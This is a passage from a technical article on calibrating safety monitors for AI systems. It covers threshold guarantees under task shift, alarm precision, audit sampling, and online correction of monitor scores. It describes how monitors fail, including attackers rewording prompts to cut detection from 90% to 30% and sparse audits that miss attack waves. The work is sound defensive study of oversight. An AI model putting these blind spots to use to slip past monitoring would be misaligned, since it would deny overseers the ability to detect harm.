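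| | Learn-then-Test | 10 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 100% | 40% |

Across the targets tested, the conformal baseline met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks. This is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. A method whose average rate is just below the target will exceed the target in many individual runs. An operator has only one calibration set, so a guarantee about the average may be less useful than it seems.

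On unseen tasks, the baseline met each target from 15% to 50% in at most 21% of runs, and the 10% target in half of the runs. At the 20% target, its average rate was nearly double the target. Exchangeability had failed, which the method cannot detect.

Learn-then-Test did better on unseen tasks largely because it had chosen more cautious thresholds. At the 20% target, its rate on seen tasks was only 10.4%, so the rate could rise under the shift and still stay below the target. Podolinsky and colleagues point out that its guarantee does not cover unseen tasks either. At the 50% target, its rate on those tasks exceeded the target in 60% of runs. They also caution that 14 runs can show trends but not precise rates, especially as some runs shared the same unseen tasks.

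They then turn the certified rates into a statement about alarms. If at least a fraction β of failures trigger an alarm, at most a fraction α of successes do, and a fraction π of attempts fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With α = 20% and β = 35%, the reported lower bound is 70.7%. More than half of the attempts in the calibration sets failed. If one attempt in 100 failed, the same certified rates would give a lower bound of only 1.7%.

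### Small audits

A few hundred new labels can replace some of these assumptions. The simplest repair is to refit only the offset, by measuring the calibration intercept on the newly labelled messages and adding it to every score. This is the right correction for base-rate shift. After any other kind of shift, it makes the average probability right but may leave individual probabilities wrong.

Refitting only the monitor's offset takes fewer labels than refitting both the offset and the slope, as Platt scaling does. For the calibrated monitor in the first section's table, refitting the offset on 1,000 random messages turned a probability of 0.01 into a value between about 0.007 and 0.014 in 95% of samples. Platt scaling gave a range of 0.0055 to 0.018. When harm is rare, precision depends on the number of harmful messages in the audit. With 15 of them, the odds are uncertain by a factor of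 at least 1.7 in either direction.

The operator also has to choose which messages to label. Sampling messages with some scores more heavily than others can reduce the number of labels needed, as long as every message has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The operator then weights each label by the inverse of that chance, so a harmful message with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 harmful messages.

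To estimate the total amount of harm, the best number of labels for each score is proportional to

N × √(q(1 − q)),

where N is the number of messages with that score and q their expected rate of harm. For the monitor in the first section's table, 100 labels would be split into about 52 at 0.01, 20 each at 0.10 and 0.50, and 8 at 0.90. More than half go to the messages that look safest, because there are so many of them. Compared with a simple random sample of 100, this cuts the standard error from about 28 harmful messages per 1,000 to about 15. If the expected rates turn out to be wrong, the estimate becomes noisier but stays correct on average.

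Many operators review only flagged messages, since reviewers have to read those anyway. In the earlier example, attackers reworded their prompts, so the monitor caught 30% of attacks instead of 90%, while attacks became three times as common. The harmful share of flagged messages was 8.3% both before and after the change, so reviewers who read every flagged message would see no difference. But the harmful share of unflagged messages rose from 0.01% to 0.21%. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged messages would have an 88% chance of finding at least one harmful message after the change, compared with about 10% before it.

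If reviewers read all flagged messages or a random sample of them, they get correct rates of harm for the scores those messages cover. The rates can be wrong if reviewers follow up user complaints, because messages that draw complaints are more likely to be harmful than others with the same score.

### Updating as labels arrive

An operator who receives a steady trickle of labels can update the correction after each one instead of refitting it at intervals. The simplest version changes only the offset. After a label y for a message with corrected probability q,

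new a = old a + η(y − q),

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, a harmful message at 0.01 raises a by 0.099 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.001. If one message in 100 at that score is harmful, the steps cancel and the offset stays where it is on average.

If the true rate at that score rises to 2%, the offset climbs slowly. After 1,000 labels at that score, the monitor would report about 0.018. A larger η makes the offset adapt faster but also makes it less stable. With η = 1, one harmful message at 0.01 multiplies all the odds by 2.7.

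In 2023, Gupta and Ramdas combined Platt scaling with online logistic regression, which updates the slope as well as the offset after each label. They added a correction that guarantees calibration over a long sequence of predictions, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shift, but it requires the true outcome after every prediction.

An operator who audits messages learns the outcomes for only a sample of them, often days late. Weighting each step by the inverse of the message's chance of selection makes the steps right on average. It also makes them much larger for messages that were unlikely to be selected, so the learning rate η must be smaller, which slows the correction. If reviewers check one in 1,000 cleared messages, a wave of 500 successful attacks will probably end before they see any of them.
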